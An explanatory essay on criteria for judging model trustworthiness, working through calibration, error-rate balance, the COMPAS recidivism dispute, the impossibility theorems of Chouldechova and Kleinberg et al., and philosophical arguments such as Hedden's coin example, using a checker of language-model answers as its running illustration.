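# Choosing Between Calibration, Equal Error Rates and Other Criteria When Judging Whether a Model Is Trustworthy

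## What evaluators measure when they ask whether a model can be trusted

Evaluators usually call a machine-learning model trustworthy when people have good grounds to rely on it for a stated purpose. They can measure how often the model is right (accuracy), compare its stated probabilities with how often things actually happen (calibration), check whether it makes mistakes equally often for different groups (error-rate balance), or check whether it declines to answer the questions it would get wrong (abstention). Some of these standards cannot be met at the same time, so an evaluator has to decide which one takes priority. This problem became widely known in 2016, through a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. It now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

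Philosophers commonly hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports, and one well-known account ties that factor to commitments and obligations. A calculator, for example, is reliable but has no obligation to give anyone the right answer. Whether an AI system can have obligations is disputed, but the answer doesn't change its error rate, and the practical problem is to determine when reliance is warranted. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, contrast warranted reliance with reliance that a system merely induces. A user may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence for it, or because it sounds fluent and confident. Karnatak et al. hold that accuracy and calibration are necessary but insufficient, because the user also needs some way to inspect and contest the particular output.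 This is a fair objection to treating statistics as the whole of trustworthiness, though the statistics are themselves hard to get right.

A model can be good enough for one job and not for another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews each result, but unacceptable if it runs unattended. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application", and leaves the choice of metrics and cut-offs to human judgment. It adds that analysis can reveal a tradeoff between two measures but not how to resolve it, which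 depends on the values at stake.

Even for a fixed purpose, a single number is not enough to judge whether a model can be trusted. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models which are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. If one reports lower confidence on the answers it gets wrong, a user knows which ones to check, whereas if the other reports the same confidence on every answer, the user must check all of them or none. Average accuracy also gives a formatting error the same weight as a deleted database. For such reasons, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) measures consistency across repeated runs, robustness to rephrasing and tool failures, and the frequency and severity of safety violations separately from average accuracy.

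Developers do not always publish the calibration figures a user would need. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, but the omission is striking in documents that long.

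### A checker and its errors

Suppose a developer has a checker, a second model that reads a language model's answers and flags those that are probably wrong. To test it, the developer takes 1,000 answers in one language and independently determines that 500 are wrong. The checker flags 400 of the wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
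| Correct answers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Here, a wrong answer is a *positive case* and a correct answer is a *negative case*. As in medical testing, "positive" means that the case has the property the test looks for, even if that property is unwelcome. The basic measures are all fractions of the counts in this table, with different denominators.

| Measure | Count | Divided by | Value |
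|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 wrong answers | all 1,000 answers | 50% |
| False positive rate | 100 correct answers flagged | all 500 correct answers | 20% |
| False negative rate, or miss rate | 100 wrong answers not flagged | all 500 wrong answers | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 wrong answers flagged | all 500 flagged answers | 80% |

The checker's accuracy is also 80%, since it sorts 800 of the 1,000 answers correctly.

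These fractions matter to different people. Someone whose correct answer might be held back wants a low false positive rate. A reviewer checking the flagged answers wants a high positive predictive value, because otherwise most of the work is wasted. Someone who reads only the answers that got through cares about the wrong answers that were missed.

The denominators are easy to confuse, especially in this example, where three of the four are 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's otherwise helpful *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone *predicted* to have the trait, when it should be a share of everyone who actually *lacks* it. Dividing by the flagged cases gives one minus the positive predictive value. For the checker, both quantities are 20%, but in the court data described below they differ enough to lead to opposite conclusions.

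### Scores, thresholds, calibration and ranking

Most checkers give each answer a *score*, here the probability that the answer is wrong, and the developer picks a *threshold*, the score above which an answer is flagged. To keep the arithmetic simple, let this checker use only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5. The 500 flagged answers then scored 0.8, and the other 500 scored 0.2.

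Of the answers that scored 0.8, 400 out of 500 are wrong, which is 80%. Of those that scored 0.2, 100 out of 500 are wrong, which is 20%. The checker is therefore *calibrated*: of the cases given score *s*, a share *s* turn out positive. Writing *S* for the score and *Y* = 1 for a positive case, the condition is

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*, for every score *s* that the checker gives.

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so a single right or wrong answer neither confirms nor refutes a score of 0.8.

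*Ranking ability* depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, wrong answers might be the positive cases, with every answer scoring either 0.8 or 0.2. If 80% of wrong answers score 0.8 and 80% of correct answers score 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

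Suppose the developer, out of caution, changes every 0.8 to 0.99 and every 0.2 to 0.6. The order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.80. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because only 80% of the answers scored 0.99 are wrong, and only 20% of those scored 0.6. The *expected calibration error*, which averages such gaps over all the answers, rises from zero to 0.295. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one), worsens from 0.16 to about 0.26. With the threshold still at 0.5, the checker now flags every answer, so it misses no wrong answers but has a false positive rate of 100%. Moving the threshold to 0.9 restores the original table. Error rates depend on both the score and the threshold, so a report that gives error rates without the threshold is incomplete.

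Strictly speaking, ranking ability is the property that separates Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's two 90% models, although they call it calibration. A model that put 90% confidence on every answer and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not indicate which answers to check. Their own example of a model that always states 70% illustrates the same point.

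In practice, too, calibration can improve when ranking ability does not. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Ranking ability improved on a benchmark of simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A developer who published only the GAIA calibration figures could have truthfully claimed progress, even though users would have been no better able to pick out the failed tasks. The size of the divergence is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had just 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed. The possibility of a divergence is still enough reason to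 report both measures.

### Comparing groups

To compare groups, an evaluator calculates the same figures separately for each one. The method is the same whether the groups are people sorted by race or sex, languages, kinds of task, or periods of use, such as the months before and after a software update. *Calibration within groups* means that the model is calibrated within each group. *Error-rate balance*, also known as equalized odds, means that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

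In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher prefers a weaker form of group calibration as a criterion of fairness. It requires only that the same score go with the same frequency of positive cases in every group, whatever that frequency is. If answers scored 0.8 were wrong 70% of the time in both English and Swahili, the checker would meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Only the weaker form makes sense for tools whose scores are not probabilities.

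### The COMPAS dispute

The debate began with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company Northpointe sold it to courts across the United States. The score is based on a questionnaire and criminal records, and race is not an input.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to later arrests, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person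 would reoffend. The table below shows their counts for black and white defendants in the upper half and the resulting rates in the lower half.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
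| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score. These errors mattered because a higher score made detention before trial more likely.

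The comparison also depends on the denominator. If ProPublica had divided by the number of defendants with medium or high scores, the figures would have been 37% for black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854), and COMPAS would have looked slightly harsher on white defendants.

Northpointe replied that its scores were fair because a given score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on about 5,000 defendants and found this roughly true at every level of the scale. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended. They also found the disparity ProPublica had reported, with false positive rates of 42% for black and 22% for white defendants.

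*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a separate rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, reached a similar result by risk band. It put the rearrest rates for white and black defendants at 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. The rates are close in the high band but differ more in the low band, where a low score somewhat understated the risk for black defendants relative to white ones. The researchers also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica had tried counting only high scores as high risk, and the disparity grew, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

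ProPublica and Northpointe both described the same data correctly. ProPublica grouped people by what they went on to do and looked at the scores they had been given, while Northpointe grouped people by score and looked at what they went on to do.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had built its two-year data set, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of the corrected 36.2%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. A more serious problem for everyone who used the data is that a new arrest is not the same as a new crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. In that case, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect how heavily each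 group is policed.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when groups differ in their base rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Better data might narrow the gap between base rates, but these criteria will conflict as long as any gap remains.

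## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

The conflict that Chouldechova proved follows from arithmetic. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the checker example, 500 of them wrong, were in Swahili, and the developer now tests the checker on 1,000 English answers, 200 of them wrong. The base rates are 50% and 20%. No set of counts can make the flags equally reliable and the error rates equal in both languages, unless the checker never flags a correct answer.

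### Chouldechova's identity

A group of *N* cases with base rate *p* contains *pN* positive cases and (1 − *p*)*N* negative ones. The checker misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of the positive cases and catches the rest, so

correct flags = *pN* × (1 − FNR).

If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. At a PPV of 80%, for instance, there is one false flag for every four correct ones. This gives

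false flags = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* negative cases gives the false positive rate, FPR. The *N* cancels, leaving

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor, the odds that a case is positive, is 1 in Swahili and 1/4 in English. If PPV and FNR are the same in both languages, so are the other two factors, and the English false positive rate must be a quarter of the Swahili one. This holds however the checker is designed, because the equation is true for any two-by-two table with at least one correct flag.

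| | Swahili | English, same PPV and misses | English, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Correct answers passed | 400 | 760 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If 80% of flagged answers are wrong and 20% of wrong answers are missed in both languages, correct answers are flagged four times as often in Swahili as in English. If instead 20% of correct answers are flagged and 20% of wrong answers are missed in both languages, half of the English flags are false alarms, compared with a fifth of the Swahili flags.

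The developer could also equalize predictive value and false positive rates and let the miss rates differ, but the result is worse. The English false positive rate cannot rise to 20% at a PPV of 80%, because even a checker that caught all 200 wrong answers could falsely flag only 50 of the 800 correct ones, or 6.25%. The Swahili rate therefore has to come down. Matching the English rate of 5% allows 25 false flags in Swahili and thus only 100 correct flags, so the checker would miss 400 of the 500 wrong answers.

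The identity allows PPV and both error rates to be equal across languages with different base rates if the checker never flags a correct answer. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every language, so the miss rates can be equal too. Such a checker could still be far from perfect. If it caught 80% of the wrong answers in each language, 17% of the unflagged Swahili answers might be wrong (100 of 600), compared with only 5% of the unflagged English ones (40 of 840). PPV does not measure this difference because it covers only flagged answers, whereas calibration applies to every score, including the low ones.

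### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole with a theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that negative cases have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that positive cases have the same average score in both groups.

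The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. If a checker gives only the scores 0 and 1, the average score of the negative cases is the false positive rate, and the average score of the positive cases is one minus the miss rate. The theorem is that a score can meet calibration and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Take all the cases in a group with score *s*. Under calibration, their scores add up to the number of positives among them. Summing over all the scores in a group, the average score equals the base rate *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of the negative cases and *y* that of the positive ones. Then

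(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so the left side is the same and the base rates must be equal. The exception is *y* = 1, where the division fails. Then *x* must be 0, so every positive case has a score of 1 and every negative case has a score of 0.

With the flags as in the middle column, 40 of the 800 unflagged English answers are wrong, so a calibrated checker would have to score each of them 0.05 instead of the 0.2 it uses in Swahili. Correct answers would then average 0.32 in Swahili and about 0.09 in English. The averages for wrong answers would be much closer, at 0.68 in Swahili and 0.65 in English.

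Better modelling doesn't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact share of positives is known for every description of a case, and the conflict still arises. It also arises when a human judge assigns the probabilities. All three conditions can hold when base rates are equal, but the score may still be uninformative. For example, giving every case the base rate as its score satisfies all three without distinguishing between cases. Relaxing the conditions helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

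None of this was entirely new in 2016. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar incompatibilities by the 1970s.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

A developer who does nothing about fairness usually ends up with a model closer to calibration than to equal error rates. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) attributes this to ordinary training, which adjusts a model to make its average prediction error as small as possible. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.3 to every answer in a batch, but 20% of the English answers and 40% of the Swahili ones are wrong. If the model can tell the languages apart, moving the English scores to 0.2 and the Swahili scores to 0.4 reduces the mean squared error by 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards calibration in each language. The same adjustment lowers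 the scores of correct English answers and raises those of correct Swahili answers, which can widen the gap between their averages, and balance requires those averages to be equal.

Liu and colleagues put a bound on the first effect. The *excess loss* is the difference between the model's average error and that of the best possible score, which uses all the available features and group membership. With squared error, the average calibration gap across groups is at most four times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.0001 guarantees an average gap of no more than 0.04. The guarantee for a single group weakens as the group shrinks. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the same excess allows a gap of up to 0.2. A model that looks excellent on average could therefore be badly calibrated for a language that makes up little of the data.

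They also proved a lower bound on the violation of balance. For the best possible score, the average gap is at least the share of the variation in outcomes that the score leaves unexplained, multiplied by the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate. In the checker example, with equal numbers of answers in each language, the base rates are 15 points above and below the overall 35%. If the calibrated scores above are the best available, they leave about half of the variation unexplained. The bound and the actual gap are then both about 0.076, so the bound is tight in this example.

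Experiments by Liu and colleagues fit the theory. They trained a simple model (logistic regression) on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, even when the model did not have the group as an input. They were also close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education, or race and gender combined. As the training set grew, the calibration gap by race shrank towards zero, but the gap in balance did not shrink.

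This makes calibration easy to achieve, but not necessarily the right criterion. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only where people would already be content with unconstrained machine learning. The guarantee depends on enough data, a flexible enough model and features that reveal the group. It covers scores trained directly on the outcome, so it does not automatically extend to the confidence a chatbot expresses in words.

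### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error rate

If the conditions cannot all be met, an obvious compromise is to keep calibration and equalize only the error that matters more. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, works out when this is possible and what is lost by doing so. The paper bases its error rates on average scores, using *x* for the negative cases, as above, and 1 − *y* for the positive ones. The rearranged equation in the proof fixes the ratio between the two errors in each group. In Swahili they must be equal, and in English the second must be four times the first. On a graph of one error against the other, each language has its own straight line, and the lines meet only where both errors are zero.

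If the scores are already as good as the data allow, a developer can keep them calibrated and equalize one error rate across groups only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. To do this, the developer picks some cases in that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration because the base rate is itself a calibrated score.

In the checker example, the average error on wrong answers is 0.32 in Swahili and 0.35 in English. To equalize them, the developer would replace the scores of one in six Swahili answers, chosen at random, with 0.5. The average Swahili error would rise to 0.35 on both wrong and correct answers. The English errors would not change, and the gap between the two languages in the average score of correct answers would widen from 0.23 to 0.26.

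Equalizing the average score of correct answers instead fails altogether. The Swahili average is 0.32, while the worst calibrated English checker, which scores every answer 0.2, reaches an average of only 0.2.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same range of outcomes in real data. On census income data, they could equalize underestimates between women and men, but doing so widened the gap in overestimates. On a heart-disease data set, they compared middle-aged adults with seniors, counting a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted error rates were already almost equal, so little had to change. On the COMPAS data, equalizing the false positives of black and white defendants while keeping calibration was impossible, for the same reason as in the Swahili case.

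"On Fairness and Calibration" argues that randomly withholding information is hard to defend in medicine or criminal justice. It is hard to disagree, since some people would get an uninformative score at random and nobody in the other group would be better off. A cleverer algorithm would not avoid the loss of accuracy, because any calibrated score that meets the constraint has the same two average errors. The paper suggests choosing one of the two goals in most cases. Where there is money to spend, collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error helps people in a way that withholding information does not.

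### Weakening calibration

Another approach keeps both kinds of balance but replaces calibration with a weaker condition. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed Base Rate Tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. Calibrated scores always satisfy it, because that difference is zero, but uncalibrated scores can satisfy it too. For example, if two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, scoring everyone in the first at 5/6 and everyone in the second at 1/2 overstates the risk by 1/6 in both.

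Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this weaker condition conflicts with balance. For any score, calibrated or not, the difference between the average score and the base rate is

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* − *p* = *x* − *p*(*x* + 1 − *y*).

Under balance, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so the difference can be the same only if the base rates are equal or *x* + 1 − *y* is zero, which again means perfect prediction. In the right-hand column of the table, if flagged answers score 0.8 and the others 0.2 in both languages, the average score is 0.5 in Swahili, which matches the base rate, but 0.39 in English, nearly double the base rate of 0.2.

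Stewart and colleagues state the same result for a version that compares ratios instead of differences, but there it needs a qualification. The checker that never flags a correct answer and catches 80% of the wrong ones is a counterexample if it scores flagged answers 1 and the rest 0. Its average score is 0.4 in Swahili and 0.16 in English, which is 80% of the base rate in both. It also has equal error rates, even though the base rates differ and it is not perfect. So the ratio version can hold together with balance, but only when every negative case gets a score of exactly zero, which few real checkers will give.

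Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that even the weaker form of group calibration Fleisher prefers conflicts with balance when balance applies to the whole distribution of scores and not just to the averages. This form requires only that each score correspond to the same frequency of positive cases in every group. The proof replaces each score with that frequency. The new scores are calibrated in both groups and still balanced, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to them.

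Some conditions weaker than calibration are compatible with balance. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed one, called Spanning, which follows from calibration but can hold alongside balance even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. However, the theorem on Base Rate Tracking implies that a balanced score that satisfies Spanning will still, on average, overstate or understate the risk by different amounts in different groups. Spanning therefore does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk in every group, as calibration would.

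### Applying the criteria to different things

Because calibration is a condition on scores and equal error rates can be a condition on flags, a developer could publish calibrated scores and then choose the flags separately so that the error rates match. Stewart and colleagues credit this approach to Reich and Vijaykumar. It is mathematically sound, but the identity still holds for the flags. To bring the English checker to a 20% rate of each error, the developer would have to flag 96% of the answers that score 0.8 and a random 16% of those that score 0.05. That adds 120 false flags and catches no additional wrong answers. The right-hand column of the table shows the result: 80% of flagged answers are wrong in Swahili and 50% in English.

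Calibrated scores do not guarantee that flags will be equally reliable across groups, even under a single threshold. If most flagged answers in one language score 0.9 and most in another score 0.6, the flags will differ in reliability even though every score is accurate. This could explain the small gap in predictive value between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for equalizing predictive values across groups by using different, partly random rules for each group. In American credit-score data, where the positive cases are borrowers who repay, the unconstrained rule had a predictive value of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for black borrowers. Among those it rejected, 20% of white borrowers and 13% of black borrowers would have repaid. After the repair, the predictive value was 91% for both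 groups, and the share of rejected borrowers who would have repaid rose to 23% in both. Accuracy fell modestly, from 88.2% to 86.8%, and the rule for white borrowers could no longer be a simple threshold. Benger and Ligett can also choose the repaired rule that comes closest to equal error rates, but even that rule does not equalize them.

In outline, the philosopher Fabian Beigang reformulates equal error rates and equal predictive value so that they apply to matched cases from the two groups. This removes the difference in base rates, so both criteria can hold. A crude version for the checker would count each wrong English answer four times, to give wrong and correct answers equal weight. The English checker with 20% error rates would then have a predictive value of 80%, the same as in Swahili.

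This is a reasonable way to test whether a checker treats comparable answers alike. It is less useful to the person who reviews the English flags, because half of those flags are still false alarms. The same caution applies to any benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every language, because the conflict may not show up in the test but will return in use if wrong answers are more common in some languages than in others.

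### Longer checklists

*The Pokémon Theorem* shows a limit to what an evaluator can gain by testing many criteria instead of relying on one pair. Matsui Smola and Smola treat a fairness criterion as a quantity whose average should be the same in both groups. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, then for any finite list of such criteria that a model satisfies, there is another that it violates.

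The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model satisfies a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to that direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list, its own direction is another criterion, which the model violates. A simpler example is two sets of scores that have the same average and spread but distributions with different shapes.

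An infinite list can close the gap, but it brings back the older conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola consider three properties that suitable infinite lists can certify: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution within each outcome, and the same meaning for each score. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can have at most one of them. For flags, they also derive a lower bound. The gap in flag rates plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the checker's flag rates on wrong and correct answers. With equal error rates of 20%, that is 30 points times 0.6, or 18 points, which is exactly the difference between flagging 50% of Swahili answers and 32% of English ones.

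The theorem on finite lists has limited practical force because the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about. For example, Swahili and English answers contain different words, so some average will always differ between them. A finite list can be enough for an evaluator whose concerns are fixed and limited. Matsui Smola and Smola note that *d* criteria are enough to certify every criterion that is a weighted sum of *d* given features. When they checked the COMPAS data against the two criteria that capture the most variation, the remaining difference between black and white defendants was too small to measure.

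## Calibration: should the same score mean the same thing for everyone?

An evaluator who cannot have both calibration and equal error rates needs a reason to prefer one of them. The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a court's risk tool understates the risk of one group of defendants by ten percentage points and overstates that of another by ten. A score of 0.7 then means an 80% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 60% chance in the second. If a judge detains everyone who scores 0.65 or more, two defendants with the same real risk of 70% will be treated differently, because the one in the first group scores 0.6 and is released, while the one in the second scores 0.8 and is detained.

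The best-known philosophical statement of this argument comes from Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Laid out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. If scores are not calibrated within groups, the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups.
2. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will then treat people with equal risks differently.
3. The difference in treatment depends on which group a person belongs to.
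4. It is unfair to treat individuals differently in virtue of their group membership when their risks are the same.

The first step is about evidence and is hard to dispute, because it nearly restates the definition of miscalibration. Most critics object to the other steps, which move from belief to fairness. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by legal scholar Deborah Hellman, accepts that equal predictive accuracy gives a score the same meaning in each group, but argues that this bears mainly on what people should believe and less on what they should do. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) adds that everyone belongs to many groups, so calibration by race alone cannot settle what a score means for a particular person.

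Hedden's claim covers only unfairness to individuals because of their group. It leaves out, for instance, an interviewer who marks someone down for poor eye contact. Hedden also grants that fairness may require only the weaker form of group calibration, which Fleisher prefers. If a score of 0.7 meant a 50% risk for everyone, the scores would be inaccurate, but nobody would fare worse because of their group.

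### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's direct argument for calibration takes up only a paragraph. Most of the work goes into eliminating its rivals, with a thought experiment.

Each person in a population receives a biased coin at random and then goes, also at random, to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor reports the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room and uses the one feature that matters, and no other method can be expected to do as well. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair.

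Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If each set of coins lands heads at exactly its labelled rate, room A gets 9 heads from the first set and 1 from the second, and room B gets 6 and 4. Both rooms therefore have a base rate of 10 in 20.

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature. The predictor satisfies calibration within groups and violates the other ten, each of which requires one of these figures to be the same in both rooms:

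| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
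| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues cannot explain these gaps, because those theorems concern groups with different base rates. Equalizing the last two rows by the method of Pleiss and colleagues would make the predictions in room A worse, because the predictor would have to ignore the labels of about nine in ten people there and score them all 0.5.

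If the coin predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, because it violates them all. Hedden thinks that violating them does not make a predictor even partly unfair, since this one is perfectly fair. A violation can still be evidence of a problem, such as a predictor that relies on group membership or on a stand-in for it. Hedden answers the objection that predictions can't be unfair unless someone acts on them by pointing out that we could attach payoffs to these predictions and still treat no one differently because of their room.

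The case does not show that calibration is enough for fairness. Scoring everyone 0.5 would be calibrated in both rooms, even though the scores would not distinguish one person from another. Hedden also expects fairness to include requirements about how a predictor works internally, which statistics about its results cannot capture.

The example also doesn't prove that calibration is necessary. Calibration holds in this fair case but might fail in another, so Hedden says only that it is "perhaps" a necessary condition. The example could hardly have counted against calibration, because a predictor that reports true chances is calibrated, in expectation, for any group. It doesn't single out calibration either, because Base Rate Tracking, which is not among the eleven criteria, also holds. The average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room.

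Calibration can require scores to depend on group membership. In a variant with unlabelled coins, every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Scores can then be calibrated within each room only if they are based on the room. Many people would object to basing scores on group membership if the groups were races. Hedden accepts that this may be a true dilemma, but would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

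### Predictions from other people's records

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the coin case but deny that it tells us much about machine learning. You can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so a tool like COMPAS must rely on the records of other defendants. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. An insurer that bases a driver's premium on the driver's own record judges what that driver did, whereas an insurer that uses the records of other people of the same age holds the driver responsible for what those people did.

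This rests on the principle that people have a right to be treated as individuals. Viganò and colleagues accept that other considerations can override it, as when a doctor uses group statistics to save a patient's life. But they suggest that when a prediction needs such a justification, the harm from its mistakes may also have to be proportionate across groups, and that equal error rates might be the right test of this. They do not claim to have shown this. Hertweck (2023) summarizes their position as a challenge to the argument's relevance for practitioners, not its correctness.

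Hedden's paper already contains a reply, because its argument doesn't depend on coins. We could take any calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default, including one built from other people's records, and randomly send the people it scores to room A or room B. If one room happens to get more of the easy cases, the error rates will differ between the rooms, but the predictor isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. Equal error rates are therefore not a general requirement for predictions based on other people's data.

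I think this defeats the objection as stated, but a narrower one remains.

A critic could say that equal error rates matter only for groups such as races, which have a history of oppression and shape people's lives in ways that a random room does not. Hedden acknowledges this difference, but would attribute any resulting unfairness to society or to how people use the predictions. The coin case can't establish this, because its rooms have no history. The right to be treated as an individual doesn't help us choose between calibration and equal error rates either, since both are averages over groups.

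### Films, parole and hiring

Calibration might also be a requirement in some settings and not in others. Loi and Heitz (2021) use two cases to argue for this in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* They equate unfairness with a form of discrimination, which roughly means treating people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, in a way that leaves its members worse off.

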